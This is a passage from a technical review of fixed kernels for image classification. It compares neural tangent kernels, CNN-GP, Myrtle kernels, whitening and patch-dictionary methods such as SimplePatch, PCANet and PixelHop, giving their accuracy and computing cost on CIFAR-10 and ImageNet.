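| 3 | 0.738 | 1.738 | 4 | 0.434 |

Greater depth makes the two inputs look more and more alike when only the last layer is trained, but slightly less alike when all layers are trained.

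For networks with global average pooling, Arora and colleagues leave the first and last layers untrained, so T starts at zero and the last layer's K drops out of the recursion. Those two layers have far fewer weights than the layers between them, so their weights would change proportionally more if trained, and the kernel might no longer stay constant.

### Pooling as averaging over shifts

A strip of four pixels shows what pooling does. Let x have one bright pixel at position 1, and let x′ have one at position 3. The pixel table then has a single nonzero entry, at (1, 3). Without pooling, the kernel uses only the main diagonal, which gives a similarity of 0, whereas pooling averages all 16 entries and gives 1/16. Comparing x with itself also gives 1/16 under pooling, so the pooled kernel does not distinguish x′ from x.

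Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, turned this observation into a theorem. They assume circular padding, which means that whatever leaves the image on one side comes back in on the other. Each diagonal of the table then holds the comparison for one particular shift, and averaging the whole table averages over all shifts:

k_pool(x, x′) = average over all shifts g of k_flat(gx, x′),

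where gx is the shifted image and k_flat is the kernel without pooling. This holds for both the CNN-GP kernel and the CNTK.

According to the theorem, kernel regression with k_pool on the original training set makes exactly the same predictions as kernel regression with k_flat on a training set that contains every shifted copy of every image. The usual name for adding altered copies like these is data augmentation. The proof is short:

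1. Let α be the weights that fit the original training set with k_pool. Give each of the G shifted copies of image i the weight αᵢ/G.
2. Shifting both images by the same amount leaves k_flat unchanged. For a copy of training image j, the sum over all the copies of image i is therefore αᵢ times the average of k_flat over all shifts, which is αᵢ k_pool(xⱼ, xᵢ).
3. Adding this up over i gives yⱼ, so the new weights fit every shifted copy. If the larger table of similarities is invertible, no other weights do.
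4. The same calculation for a new image shows that the two predictions agree.

The saving is large because a CIFAR image has 1,024 shifts. The augmented training set would have 51 million images, and its table would have about a million times as many entries as the original.

The theorem requires both tables to be invertible. This condition fails if an image equals one of its own shifted copies, as a plain grey square does, but photographs almost never have this property. Li and colleagues used zero padding and a small penalty λ in their experiments, so the equivalence is only approximate there.

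Mirror images can be handled in the same way, but pooling does not include them automatically. One can include them by averaging k(x, x′) with the kernel for the mirrored x. This doubles the number of comparisons but does not enlarge the table.

### Local average pooling

Training on all shifts is poorly suited to photographs, because with circular padding a shift of half the image's width can leave a frog's head at the right edge and its legs at the left. Li and colleagues therefore allow only shifts of up to c pixels in each direction, and average the kernel over independent shifts of the two images. They call this local average pooling. With c = 0 there is no pooling, and with zero padding and c equal to the image's width it becomes global average pooling.

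The result is still a weighted sum of the entries of the same table. Away from the edges, an entry whose two positions differ by d pixels horizontally gets a weight proportional to 2c + 1 − |d|, with a similar factor for the vertical difference. With c = 4, a horizontal displacement of 4 pixels gets 5/9 of the weight of zero displacement, and a displacement of 9 pixels gets zero weight. An object that has moved slightly still counts as similar, but less so the further it has moved. In a finite network, the corresponding layer comes just before the readout and replaces each value with the average over a square of 2c + 1 by 2c + 1 positions.

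The exact equivalence with augmentation doesn't hold for local pooling. The proof only works for a set of shifts in which any two combine to give another member of the set, and a set limited to small shifts fails this condition because, for example, two shifts of 4 pixels make a shift of 8. Local pooling is still a sensible way to express that small shifts should not matter, but c has to be tuned. The best c in the experiments was 12 or 16 pixels for CIFAR-10 but only 4 for a dataset of centred pictures of clothes.

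### Kernels without the tangent term

The steps of the CNN-GP recursion make sense without any reference to infinite networks. Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, start from a "bag of features", meaning a collection of vectors with labelled positions. An image is one, with a vector of three colour values at each pixel. They then combine three operations, each of which has a simple effect on the inner products:

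| Operation | Effect on the vectors | Effect on the kernel | Counterpart in a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | joins the vectors of neighbouring positions into a longer one | adds the entries at matching offsets | convolution |
| Downsampling | averages the vectors in a block | averages the entries over all pairs of positions in the two blocks | average pooling |
| Embedding | maps each vector to a new, usually much longer one | applies a fixed function to each entry | ReLU or other nonlinearity |

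Concatenating feature vectors adds their inner products, because ⟨(a, b), (c, d)⟩ = ⟨a, c⟩ + ⟨b, d⟩. Averaging feature vectors averages the inner products over all pairs, as multiplying out the product of two averages shows. The embedding requires a function that depends only on the inner product of the two vectors and their lengths, so the long vectors never have to be written out. Any sequence of these operations gives a valid kernel, because each step describes actual feature vectors.

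Shankar and colleagues build a kernel by listing the layers of a simple network and applying the matching operation for each in turn. Their networks use only 3 × 3 convolutions, ReLUs and 2 × 2 average pooling. Each pooling step halves the height and width of both images, which leaves one sixteenth of the entries in the table. Five pooling steps therefore reduce the table for a pair of 32 × 32 images from about a million entries to a single number.

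With the ReLU embedding, the result is the CNN-GP kernel of the same network, because the average inner product of the outputs of random convolutional layers follows the same rules. The computation needs no tangent term or second table. Omitting them did not reduce accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 these kernels were more accurate than the CNTKs in the comparison, though the architectures also differed.

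The algebra also makes it easy to replace the ReLU with something else. Shankar and colleagues often use a normalised Gaussian kernel, which for vectors of length 1 is e^(cos θ − 1), and they find it slightly faster and numerically more stable. A single step of each kind gives these similarities:

| Angle between the vectors | ReLU | Gaussian | Tangent kernel, divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
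| 10° | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.958 |
| 60° | 0.609 | 0.607 | 0.471 |
| 90° | 0.318 | 0.368 | 0.159 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.135 | 0 |

The ReLU and Gaussian kernels are nearly interchangeable up to 60 degrees. The tangent kernel falls faster, and the difference is visible by 10 degrees. Near zero, the first two fall with the square of the angle, so their peaks are rounded, while the tangent kernel has a sharp peak because the factor 1 − θ/π in its tangent term falls in proportion to the angle.

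### Laplace and exponential kernels

The Laplace kernel, e^(−c‖x − z‖), is much older and has the same sharp peak. The constant c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, compared it with the NTK of a fully connected ReLU network with offsets, for inputs of length 1. They proved that for a two-layer network, kernel regression chooses from the same set of functions with either kernel. For deeper networks, they proved that the NTK's set contains the Laplace kernel's, and Chen and Xu later showed that the two sets are equal. The Gaussian kernel allows only a smaller set of very smooth functions. Regression with the NTK and the Laplace kernel can still choose different functions, because the kernels penalise roughness by different amounts, but the differences were small in Geifman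 and colleagues' experiments.

These theorems are about fully connected networks. For images, Geifman and colleagues tested a hierarchical version experimentally, using the Laplace kernel, the Gaussian kernel and a family of exponential kernels that includes both. They applied the kernel to pairs of 3 × 3 patches, then to 3 × 3 patches of the resulting values, and so on through the layers, as the CNTK does. On CIFAR-10, without global pooling, all three came within about 1.2 percentage points of the CNTK's accuracy. The exact function at each step therefore seems to matter much less than the repeated comparison of small patches, at least without pooling.

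## How accurate are these kernels, and what do they cost?

*Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports the highest known accuracy for a fixed kernel on CIFAR-10, 91.2%. A trained network of similar design reaches 96.0%. The gap is smaller when the network is trained without the usual training aids, and some simple networks are less accurate than the corresponding kernels. But computing such a kernel takes hundreds of GPU hours for CIFAR-10 and would take hundreds of millions for full-size ImageNet photographs.

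### From 77% to 91% on CIFAR-10

| Kernel | New ingredient | Kernel accuracy | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, 11-layer CNTK | exact computation with global pooling | 77.4% | 82.9% |
| Li and colleagues, CNN-GP | local average pooling | 80.8% | – |
| Li and colleagues, CNN-GP | patches from the training images, and flips | 88.9% | – |
| Shankar and colleagues, ten layers | pooling between layers, whitening, flips | 89.8% | 93.4% with flips, 96.0% with full augmentation |
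| Adlam and colleagues, ten layers, tuned | 20 times as many training images | 91.2% | 96.0% (similar design) |

The first exact CNTK reached 77.4%, ten points above the best earlier fixed kernel. Arora and colleagues compared it with a network of 1,024 channels per layer, trained without data augmentation, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or batch normalisation (which rescales each channel's responses during training). The infinite-width theory does not cover these three techniques. Without pooling, the same 11-layer kernel reached 65.9%, 11.5 points lower.

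Depth helped the networks more than the kernels. Without pooling, the three-layer kernel was more accurate than the three-layer network (64.5% against 60.0%), but with 21 layers the network reached 75.6% and the kernel 64.1%.

Li and colleagues got 80.8% by replacing global with local pooling, and 82.2% by also adding mirror images of the training images (flips). Preprocessing brought a larger gain. They cut 2,048 random 5 × 5 patches out of the training images, whitened them, and used them and their mirror images as the filters of an extra first layer. Applying the CNN-GP kernel to the outputs of this layer instead of the pixels gave 87.3% without flips and 88.9% with them. That is about the accuracy of AlexNet, but the kernel now depends on the training images. The patches were also a strong method without the kernel, reaching 85.6% with 256,000 patches and flips. The kernel accuracies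 are the best of many combinations of depth and pooling width, all measured on the test images. This probably inflates them only slightly, because neighbouring combinations differ by a few tenths of a point.

Shankar and colleagues whitened the images but did not use the patches. Their kernels are based on Myrtle, a family of simple networks with average pooling between the convolutional layers. Accuracy was 85.8% with five layers, 86.6% with seven and 87.5% with ten. Replacing the ReLU step with the Gaussian one raised the ten-layer result to 88.2%, and adding flipped images raised it to 89.8%.

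The ten-layer Myrtle network reached 91.2% without augmentation and 93.4% with flips, three to four points ahead of the kernel under equal conditions. Reaching 96.0% also required random crops and cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. Training a network on a new variant of every image in each pass takes almost no extra computation, but in kernel regression each variant is another training example. With 100 variants per image, the similarity table would have 10,000 times as many entries, and Shankar and colleagues estimate that solving the linear system could take a million times as long.

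Adlam and colleagues trained on 20 variants of each image, or a million images. They made most of the variants by applying one random change, such as a shift in colour, brightness or contrast, followed by a random crop and flip. They also tuned the kernel's design, including the filter sizes, the nonlinearity and the strength of the whitening. They tested each design with 1,280 training images because using the full dataset would have taken far too much computation. Arora and colleagues had earlier found that a kernel's accuracy with 2,000 training images was a good guide to its accuracy with the full dataset.

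### A fresh test set

CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of 2,000 test images for the same ten classes. It is harder than the original, and the kernels' accuracy is 11 to 12 percentage points lower on it.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-layer kernel, flips | 89.8% | 78.3% | 11.5 |
| Tuned kernel, 20 variants per image | 91.2% | 79.4% | 11.8 |
| Ten-layer network, no augmentation | 91.2% | 79.9% | 11.3 |
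| Ten-layer network, flips | 93.4% | 84.8% | 8.6 |
| Ten-layer network, full augmentation | 96.0% | 89.8% | 6.2 |

The size of the drop seems to depend on how accurate a classifier is, not on whether it is a kernel. The best networks lose much less than the tuned kernel, but the network in the third row, which has the same CIFAR-10 accuracy as the kernel, also has nearly the same accuracy on the new images. With only 2,000 new images, a difference of half a point is too small to be meaningful.

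The 89.8% involved some tuning on the test data. Shankar and colleagues adjusted the training labels slightly, using predictions for each image from all the others, and chose the strength of the adjustment by its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. The adjustment raised accuracy by only about 0.3 points, and it helped by the same amount on the fresh test set, CIFAR-10.1, which suggests that the gain was not specific to the original test images.

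### Finite and infinite networks

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) is the most systematic comparison. It computes the kernels of three architectures and also trains the finite networks, first as the theory assumes (with a small learning rate and no weight decay) and then with the usual improvements. The kernels in this table are for training only the last layer.

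| Architecture | Kernel | Basic network | Kernel, whitening and augmentation | Network, augmentation and tuned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 58.6% | 47.8% | 62.4% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, 8 layers, no pooling | 66.7% | 60.7% | 73.2% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, 8 layers, global pooling | 78.0% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 86.7% |

In the basic comparison, the kernel is more accurate than the finite network for the two architectures without pooling, by 11 and 6 points. This is partly because a finite network's predictions vary with its random starting weights, while the kernel gives the average prediction. When Lee and colleagues averaged 64 fully connected networks with different starting weights, accuracy rose to about 58%, the same as the kernel's. For the architecture with pooling, averaging put the networks further ahead of the kernel.

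With the usual training methods, networks then overtake the kernels. A large learning rate and weight decay each move the weights away from the region where the kernel describes the network, even when the network is wide. Each typically added a point or two of accuracy. Weight decay combined with early stopping added 10 to 15 points for the network without pooling, which has to learn from examples to ignore small shifts. More examples help the kernel too. Adlam and colleagues raised a kernel of this type to 81.3% accuracy by using 20 variants of each image.

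Lee and colleagues found that increasing λ, the constant in the kernel's linear system, had much the same effect as stopping gradient descent earlier, and that comparisons between kernels are unreliable unless λ is tuned for each one.

With λ tuned, the kernel for training only the last layer was usually more accurate than the tangent kernel on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of clothing pictures. This is odd if one thinks of the tangent kernel as the better-trained network. The differences were mostly about one percentage point. Li and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80.8% accuracy for their best last-layer kernel (CNN-GP) and 80.1% for their best tangent kernel (CNTK). Since the tangent kernel also needs about twice the memory and computation, there is little practical reason to prefer it for images.

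### Small training sets

Kernels looked most promising for small datasets, where a network has few examples to learn its features from. Shankar and colleagues trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10, drawing 20 subsets of each size, and compared their results with accuracies Arora and others had published for a 14-layer CNTK.

| Training images | CNTK | 5-layer network | 5-layer network, batch normalisation | 5-layer kernel | 10-layer kernel |
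|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.3% | 11.3% | 19.6% | 17.2% | 19.2% |
| 160 | 30.5% | 20.4% | 40.0% | 38.6% | 41.9% |
| 1,280 | 48.9% | 53.3% | 61.9% | 60.5% | 64.4% |

With 160 images, all three kernels are far more accurate than the plain network. Adding batch normalisation nearly doubles the network's accuracy and puts it slightly ahead of the kernel with the same five layers. The plain network's low accuracy was therefore due to poor training and is not evidence for kernels. Shankar and colleagues conclude that a properly trained network beats both the CNTK and their own kernels on small datasets. Their results support this for the five-layer kernel, but with 160 or 1,280 images the ten-layer kernel is two to three points more accurate than the network. They did not train a ten-layer network on these subsets, so it is unclear whether the kernel would also beat one.

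Batch normalisation also matters on CIFAR-100, where each class has 500 training images. Without augmentation, the ten-layer kernel reached 65.3% accuracy, about the same as the plain network's 64.7%, but batch normalisation raised the network to 70.3%. With flip augmentation, the kernel reached 68.2% and the network with batch normalisation reached 74.7%.

The tangent kernel's reputation on small datasets also came from tests on 90 tabular datasets, where its average accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 81.0% for the Gaussian kernel. The original tests used a single validation split to choose each kernel's settings. When Shankar and colleagues averaged over four splits instead, the tangent kernel lost its lead, with 83.2% to the Gaussian kernel's 83.4%.

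### More training images

CIFAR-10 is too small to show how kernels behave with much more data, so Adlam and colleagues turned to CIFAR-5m, a set of several million artificial images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. They found that the squared error on test images follows a power law,

error ≈ C n^(−α),

where n is the number of training images and C and α are constants. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in n reduces the error by the same proportion. The pattern held over four to five factors of ten, after a slower start below about 100 images. The largest experiment used five million images, for the convolutional kernel without pooling. For the more expensive Myrtle kernel, the limit was 1.6 million.

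The exponent α was larger for the more complex kernels, so pooling and convolution make each additional training image more useful. It was also larger when the test images were more like the training images, so the error fell fastest on held-out artificial images, more slowly on the real CIFAR-10 test set, and most slowly on CIFAR-10.1. Adlam and colleagues saw no sign that the improvement was about to end.

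With 1.6 million artificial images, the Myrtle kernel reached 89.5% on held-out artificial images and 89.1% on the real test set. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-5m had reached 89.4% and 89.0%. This is the closest match between a fixed kernel and a modern network in these experiments, but the artificial images may partly explain it. They are imitations of real photographs, and both classifiers do worse on the real test set than the Myrtle network does after training on 50,000 real images with augmentation.

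Adlam and colleagues also tested the tuned kernel on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images from 200 of the ImageNet classes, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The kernel reached 44.7% accuracy. They cite 43.1% for ResNet-18 and 45.4% for a newer network called ConvMixer, both without augmentation. Augmentation takes little extra compute for a network, so the two network figures understate what networks can do on this dataset. The kernel was more accurate at 64 × 64 pixels than on smaller versions of the same images, and its accuracy improved faster with more data.

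### Computing time and storage

For n images of P × Q pixels and a kernel with L layers, the computing time grows in proportion to

n² (PQ)² L.

The first factor counts pairs of images, and the second counts pairs of positions within each pair of images. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels compares each pair of images in a single step. According to Adlam and colleagues, this takes less than one GPU minute for the whole of CIFAR-10, compared with about 300 GPU hours for the Myrtle kernel. The extra computation reduces the error rate from around 40% to around 10%. CIFAR-10 has about 1.8 billion pairs of images, so 300 GPU hours is about 0.6 milliseconds per pair.

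Other estimates of GPU time for CIFAR-10 are higher. Shankar and colleagues needed about 1,000 GPU hours for their largest kernels. Li and colleagues also report roughly 1,000, but their total covers every depth and pooling width they tried, because computing a deep kernel also produces the shallower ones. Lee and colleagues report 1,200 for a kernel with global pooling. Unlike the Myrtle kernel, it cannot shrink the table of positions between layers. The studies also used different hardware and numerical precision.

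Training a network takes far less time than using these kernels. *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2024) reports 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network based on ResNet-20. Each pass through the data took about 45 seconds on one GPU, so the 1,200 passes took about 15 hours.

Fitting a kernel accurately can require 64-bit numbers, which take twice the space of 32-bit numbers and which most GPUs process much more slowly. The eigenvalues of the similarity table shrink quickly, especially with global pooling, and the smallest ones carry some of the information that the fit needs. Lee and colleagues found that with 32-bit numbers, rounding errors exceed these eigenvalues once there are about 10,000 training images. With 64-bit numbers, this should not happen until there are about ten billion.

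The table also has to be stored. For five million images it has 25 trillion entries of 8 bytes each, or 200 terabytes. Since k(x, x′) = k(x′, x), only half the entries are needed, and Adlam and colleagues kept about 100 terabytes on disk in some 500,000 blocks. With simpler kernels, people save this space by recomputing entries as needed. That is impractical here because computing the entries once already takes most of the total time.

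Solving the linear system directly takes time proportional to n³. Adlam and colleagues instead used conjugate gradients, which improves an approximate solution step by step. Each step multiplies the table by a vector, which many machines can do in parallel. They also tried four approximations that need less computation, such as describing every image by its similarities to a random sample of the training images. All four were clearly less accurate than conjugate gradients on the full table, even with samples or blocks of 50,000 images.

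### Full-size ImageNet

The main obstacle to using these kernels on ImageNet is now the size of the images rather than their number. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, fewer than the 1.6 million for which Adlam and colleagues computed the Myrtle kernel. But an image of 224 × 224 pixels is seven times as wide and as high as a CIFAR image, so it has 49 times as many positions, and each pair of images takes 49² = 2,401 times as much computation.

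The 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 take 300 GPU hours. Scaling up from that, the ImageNet training set would take about 140,000 GPU hours at 32 × 32 pixels and over 300 million at 224 × 224, or some 37,000 years on a single GPU. Faster hardware reduces these times, but not by a factor of thousands.

The 1,000 classes are a lesser problem. The linear system needs one solution per class, 100 times as many as for CIFAR-10, but they all use the same table. Augmentation is less practical, because even adding a flipped copy of each training image makes the table four times as large. Adlam and colleagues think further progress will require approximating the comparison of each pair of images, not only the linear system. Thiry and colleagues did apply a much simpler convolutional kernel to ImageNet, using a single layer of image patches and a linear classifier.

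In October 2024, Milsom and colleagues still listed 91.2% as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy for a fixed kernel. The higher accuracies in their comparison come from deep kernel machines, which use labels to adjust the table of similarities at each layer and so learn features without network weights. *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (2023) reports 92.7% for this approach, and Milsom and colleagues raised it to 94.5%. The best trained network with the same architecture reached 95.4%. The 2023 paper omits ImageNet because the method did not yet have numerical techniques efficient enough for high-resolution images.

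## How much accuracy comes from the statistics of the training images?

On CIFAR-10, using the training images without their labels raises the accuracy of a fixed-feature classifier by 5 to 8 percentage points, according to results that Thiry and colleagues collected, which removes 27% to 38% of the errors. The gain comes from whitening the pixels or using small patches of the images as filters. A single layer of patches with a linear readout also reaches 36.0% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, about ten points more than scattering with a linear readout.

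### Whitening

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so much of the difference between two patches is in overall brightness. Whitening rescales the patches so that rarer kinds of difference count equally.

A 6 × 6 colour patch is a list of 108 numbers. Many such patches together give a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, a 108 × 108 table of how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. The whitened version of a patch p is

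W(p − μ), with W = (λI + Σ)^(−1/2).

If λ is zero, the formula divides the patch's component along each principal direction of Σ by the standard deviation in that direction. A small positive λ keeps it from magnifying directions in which patches hardly vary.

Suppose a patch has only two pixels, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The patches then have variance 1.9 in the direction where both pixels rise or fall together and 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Raising both pixels by 1 moves the patch by 1.41, as does raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1. After whitening with λ = 0, the first change has length 1.03 and the second 4.47, so an edge between the pixels affects the distance between patches much more than a change in lighting does.

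The whitening matrices for a given Σ differ only by a rotation. Rotations leave distances unchanged, so a classifier that depends only on distances between whitened patches works equally well with any of them.

### Patches as filters

Adam Coates, Honglak Lee and Andrew Ng published the basic patch method in 2011. It has five steps:

1. Cut small patches, often 6 × 6 pixels, from the training images.
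2. Whiten them and keep them as a dictionary of filters.
3. Compare every patch of a new image with every dictionary patch, and apply a simple nonlinear function to the results.
4. Pool the responses over regions of the image.
5. Fit a linear readout to the pooled responses.

Only the last step uses labels. The resulting convolutional network has one layer of filters, which are pieces of photographs. Some versions first group the patches by k-means clustering and use the cluster averages as filters. Tu and colleagues skipped the clustering and used 512 randomly chosen patches, which gave 4,096 features per image. On CIFAR-10, a linear readout on these features was 74.3% accurate, and a Gaussian kernel on them was 83.6%.

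Larger dictionaries improve accuracy. *PCANet* (Chan, Jia and colleagues, 2014) lists 79.6% accuracy for 4,000 k-means filters. Benjamin Recht and colleagues later reached 85.6% with a larger dictionary. Thiry and colleagues give its size as 200,000 patches, but Li and colleagues give it as 256,000.

### SimplePatch on CIFAR-10

Thiry and colleagues simplified step 3 and made the method fast enough for ImageNet. A 32 × 32 image contains 27 × 27 = 729 overlapping 6 × 6 patches. For each patch, their classifier, SimplePatch, computes the distance to every dictionary patch and records a 1 for the nearest 40% and a 0 for the rest. For example, a patch at distances 3.1, 0.9, 2.2, 1.4 and 4.0 from a dictionary of five patches gets the code (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). The code shows which dictionary patches are near but not how near. The dictionary also includes the negative of each patch, with light and dark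 exchanged, because this improved accuracy.

Ranking the distances takes only a convolution. For a dictionary patch d,

‖Wp − Wd‖² = ‖Wp‖² − 2⟨p, WᵀWd⟩ + ‖Wd‖²,

and the first term is the same for every d. The other two terms require one filter, WᵀWd, and one constant per dictionary patch.

SimplePatch then pools the codes over 5 × 5 windows spaced three positions apart, which leaves 8 × 8 positions. To shrink the linear readout on these pooled codes, Thiry and colleagues factorise it into two linear maps. The first compresses the code at each position to 128 numbers. The second turns each 6 × 6 block of positions into ten class scores, and the classifier averages the scores over all the blocks. For codes with 60,000 entries, this reduces the number of weights from 21.6 million to about 7.7 million.

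Two linear maps in a row make another linear map, so each class score is still a weighted sum of the features. But fitting both maps together is not a convex problem, so SimplePatch lacks one advantage of an ordinary linear readout.

| Method | Dictionary patches | Readout | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coates, Lee and Ng, hard coding | 1,000 | linear | 68.6% |
| Tu and colleagues | 512 | linear | 74.3% |
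| Recht and colleagues | about 200,000 | linear | 85.6% |
| SimplePatch | 2,048 | linear | 82.5% |
| SimplePatch | 10,000 | linear | 85.6% |
| SimplePatch | 60,000 | linear | 86.7% |
| SimplePatch, soft coding | 60,000 | linear | 86.9% |
| SimplePatch | – | one hidden layer | 88.5% |

Soft coding, which replaces the ones and zeros with a smooth function of distance, raises accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the exact distances seem to add little that the readout can use. SimplePatch matches the result of Recht and colleagues with about a twentieth of the patches. Some of this reduction may come from training the readout with random crops and flips, since leaving them out lowered accuracy by about 2 points in Thiry and colleagues' tests with 2,048 patches.

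In another test, training a dictionary of 2,048 patches together with the readout changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. Randomly chosen patches were therefore about as good as filters fitted to the labels, at least for a single layer of this size. Taking the patches from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The dictionary seems to help mainly by capturing what photographs look like in general, rather than what is specific to CIFAR-10.

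Replacing the patches with random noise, on the other hand, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, probably because patches of photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible patches. Thiry and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of photograph patches, which is roughly the number of independent ways a patch can vary. Even after whitening, it was only about 10% of the number of values in a patch, or about 11 for a patch of 108 values. In a space with a hundred independent directions, most random points are nearly the same distance from any given patch, so a list of the nearest ones is not very informative. Dictionary patches from photographs vary in the same few ways as the patches of a new image, so their distances from those patches differ more.

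### SimplePatch on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Thiry and colleagues used 2,048 patches and reduced the images to 64 × 64 or 128 × 128 pixels to save computation. They cite earlier work in which reducing images to 64 × 64 lowered the accuracy of standard networks by 5% to 10%.

| Image size | Patch size | Readout | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 6 × 6 | linear | 33.2% | 54.3% |
| 128 × 128 | 12 × 12 | linear | 35.9% | 57.4% |
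| 128 × 128, soft coding | 12 × 12 | linear | 36.0% | 57.6% |
| 64 × 64 | 6 × 6 | one hidden layer | 39.4% | 62.1% |

A 12 × 12 patch of the larger image covers the same part of the scene as a 6 × 6 patch of the smaller one, so the 2.7-point gain comes from finer detail rather than a wider view.

With a linear readout, SimplePatch is well ahead of scattering, which reaches 26.1% top-1 accuracy on 224 × 224 images. Scattering moves ahead with nonlinear readouts. One hidden layer raises SimplePatch by about 6 points to 39.4%, while two hidden layers raise scattering by 16 points to 42.0%. The comparison is rough because the image sizes and readouts differ, but it suggests that patches help mostly by putting information about the classes into a form that a linear readout can use. Scattering features may contain just as much of this information.

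Thiry and colleagues also compare SimplePatch with trained networks that see only small parts of the image at a time. The linear version of SimplePatch has a higher top-5 accuracy than trained networks with one and two hidden layers, which they list at 26% and 44%. BagNet, a trained 50-layer network that classifies images from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, reaches 70.0%. SimplePatch with a hidden layer reaches 62.1%, which they call competitive with BagNet. That description is generous given the 8-point gap, although BagNet also had the advantage of full-size images.

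### PCANet

PCANet, by Chan and colleagues, also gets its filters without gradient training, using principal component analysis (PCA). It collects all the patches of the training images, subtracts each patch's mean, and takes the leading eigenvectors of the patches' covariance matrix as filters. It then filters the images and repeats the procedure on the results to get a second set of filters.

PCANet has no nonlinear step between its two stages. After the second stage, it keeps only the signs of the responses. With eight second-stage filters, the eight signs at each position form a binary number from 0 to 255. For example, if only the first, third, fourth and eighth responses are positive, the number is 1 + 4 + 8 + 128 = 141. The features are histograms of these numbers over blocks of the image, and the readout is a linear SVM.

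Without data augmentation, PCANet reached 77.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 78.7% when Chan and colleagues combined filters of two sizes. K-means filters scored a few points higher in the same paper's comparison.

Their experiments on other datasets are more informative because they compare PCA filters with random filters and with filters from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), all in the same architecture. LDA uses labels to find the directions that best separate the classes. The table gives error rates for the two-stage versions.

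| Dataset | Random filters | PCA filters | LDA filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.63% | 0.66% | 0.62% |
| MNIST digits on random noise | 13.47% | 6.19% | 6.81% |
| MNIST digits on photographs | 11.65% | 10.95% | 12.42% |
| Rotated MNIST digits on photographs | 43.69% | 35.48% | 38.54% |
| CUReT textures | 0.46% | 0.39% | 0.54% |

Random filters do as well as PCA and LDA filters on ordinary digits. When the background contains noise, using image statistics halves the error rate, and it also helps when the digits are rotated and placed over photographs. Adding labels through LDA did not improve on PCA in any of the harder tests, which agrees with Thiry and colleagues' results for a trained dictionary. But LDA is a limited way to use labels, and these networks are shallow, so this is weak evidence about what training many layers together can achieve.

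### PixelHop

PixelHop, from a group at the University of Southern California, also computes filters from covariances. Chen and Kuo (2019), in *PixelHop*, describe a classifier with four stages. Each stage joins the values at a pixel with those of its eight neighbours and compresses the result using a variant of PCA called the Saab transform. One Saab filter measures the average of the neighbourhood, and the others are principal components of what remains. *GUSL-Dehaze* (2025), which applies the same features to removing haze from photographs, writes each output as

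z_k = u_k · v + c_k,

where v is the neighbourhood, u_k the filter and c_k a constant. Chen and Kuo use this constant in place of the rectifier of an ordinary network, to avoid confusion between positive and negative responses.

In the first two stages, about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gave nearly the same filters as all 50,000, and in the last two stages about 2,500 were enough.

However, PixelHop uses labels before its final classifier. It divides the training images of each class into five clusters and fits a linear regression from the features to the 50 clusters. A Gaussian SVM then classifies the images from the regression's outputs. The features are therefore partly learned, although by solving linear equations rather than by gradient descent. The labels may contribute little at this step. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, replacing the regression with PCA lowered accuracy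 with the last stage's features only from 89.9% to 89.1%.

| Method | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| PixelHop | 71.4% |
| PixelHop+, with several kinds of pooling | 72.7% |
| PixelHop++ | 66.8% |
| E-PixelHop | 76.2% |
| LeNet-5, slightly enlarged and trained | 68.7% |

*PixelHop++* (Chen, Rouhsedaghat and colleagues, 2020) was meant to be small, and has 115,623 parameters compared with 395,006 for the enlarged LeNet-5. It computes the Saab filters separately for each channel and uses labels to select features. *E-PixelHop* (Yang, Magoulianitis and Kuo, 2021) uses labels much more heavily. It trains classifiers on the features at every position, combines their predictions, and then trains a further classifier for each pair of classes to decide between the two most likely answers. It is still 6 points less accurate than SimplePatch with 2,048 patches and a linear readout.

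The group now calls its approach "green learning". *Green Learning* (Kuo and Madni, 2022) presents it as a lower-energy alternative to deep learning. Recent work mostly applies the Saab features to other tasks. *GreenPhase* (2026) uses them to find the arrival times of earthquake waves, and *Interpretable and backpropagation-free Green Learning for efficient multi-task echocardiographic segmentation and classification* (2026) uses a three-dimensional version on ultrasound recordings of the heart.

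For image classification, the group has moved towards filters that depend on labels. Wang and Mishra (2023), in *Enhancing Edge Intelligence with Highly Discriminant LNT Features*, split the classes into two sets in many ways, solve a least-squares problem for each split, and use the solutions as new features. The group's laboratory, MCL, now builds convolution filters with LDA, but its description of this work includes no accuracy figures. *Deep Residual Compensation Convolutional Network without Backpropagation* (2023) also computes LDA filters, giving every patch the label of its whole image, so a patch of sky in a photograph of a ship is labelled "ship".

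### Convolutional kernel networks

Julien Mairal and colleagues introduced convolutional kernel networks in 2014. Like the infinite-width kernels, these networks use a kernel to compare image patches, but they replace the exact kernel with a finite list of features. Each patch's features are based on its similarities to a dictionary of anchor patches, which can come from the training images. The network then pools the features, and the next layer treats the result as a new image.

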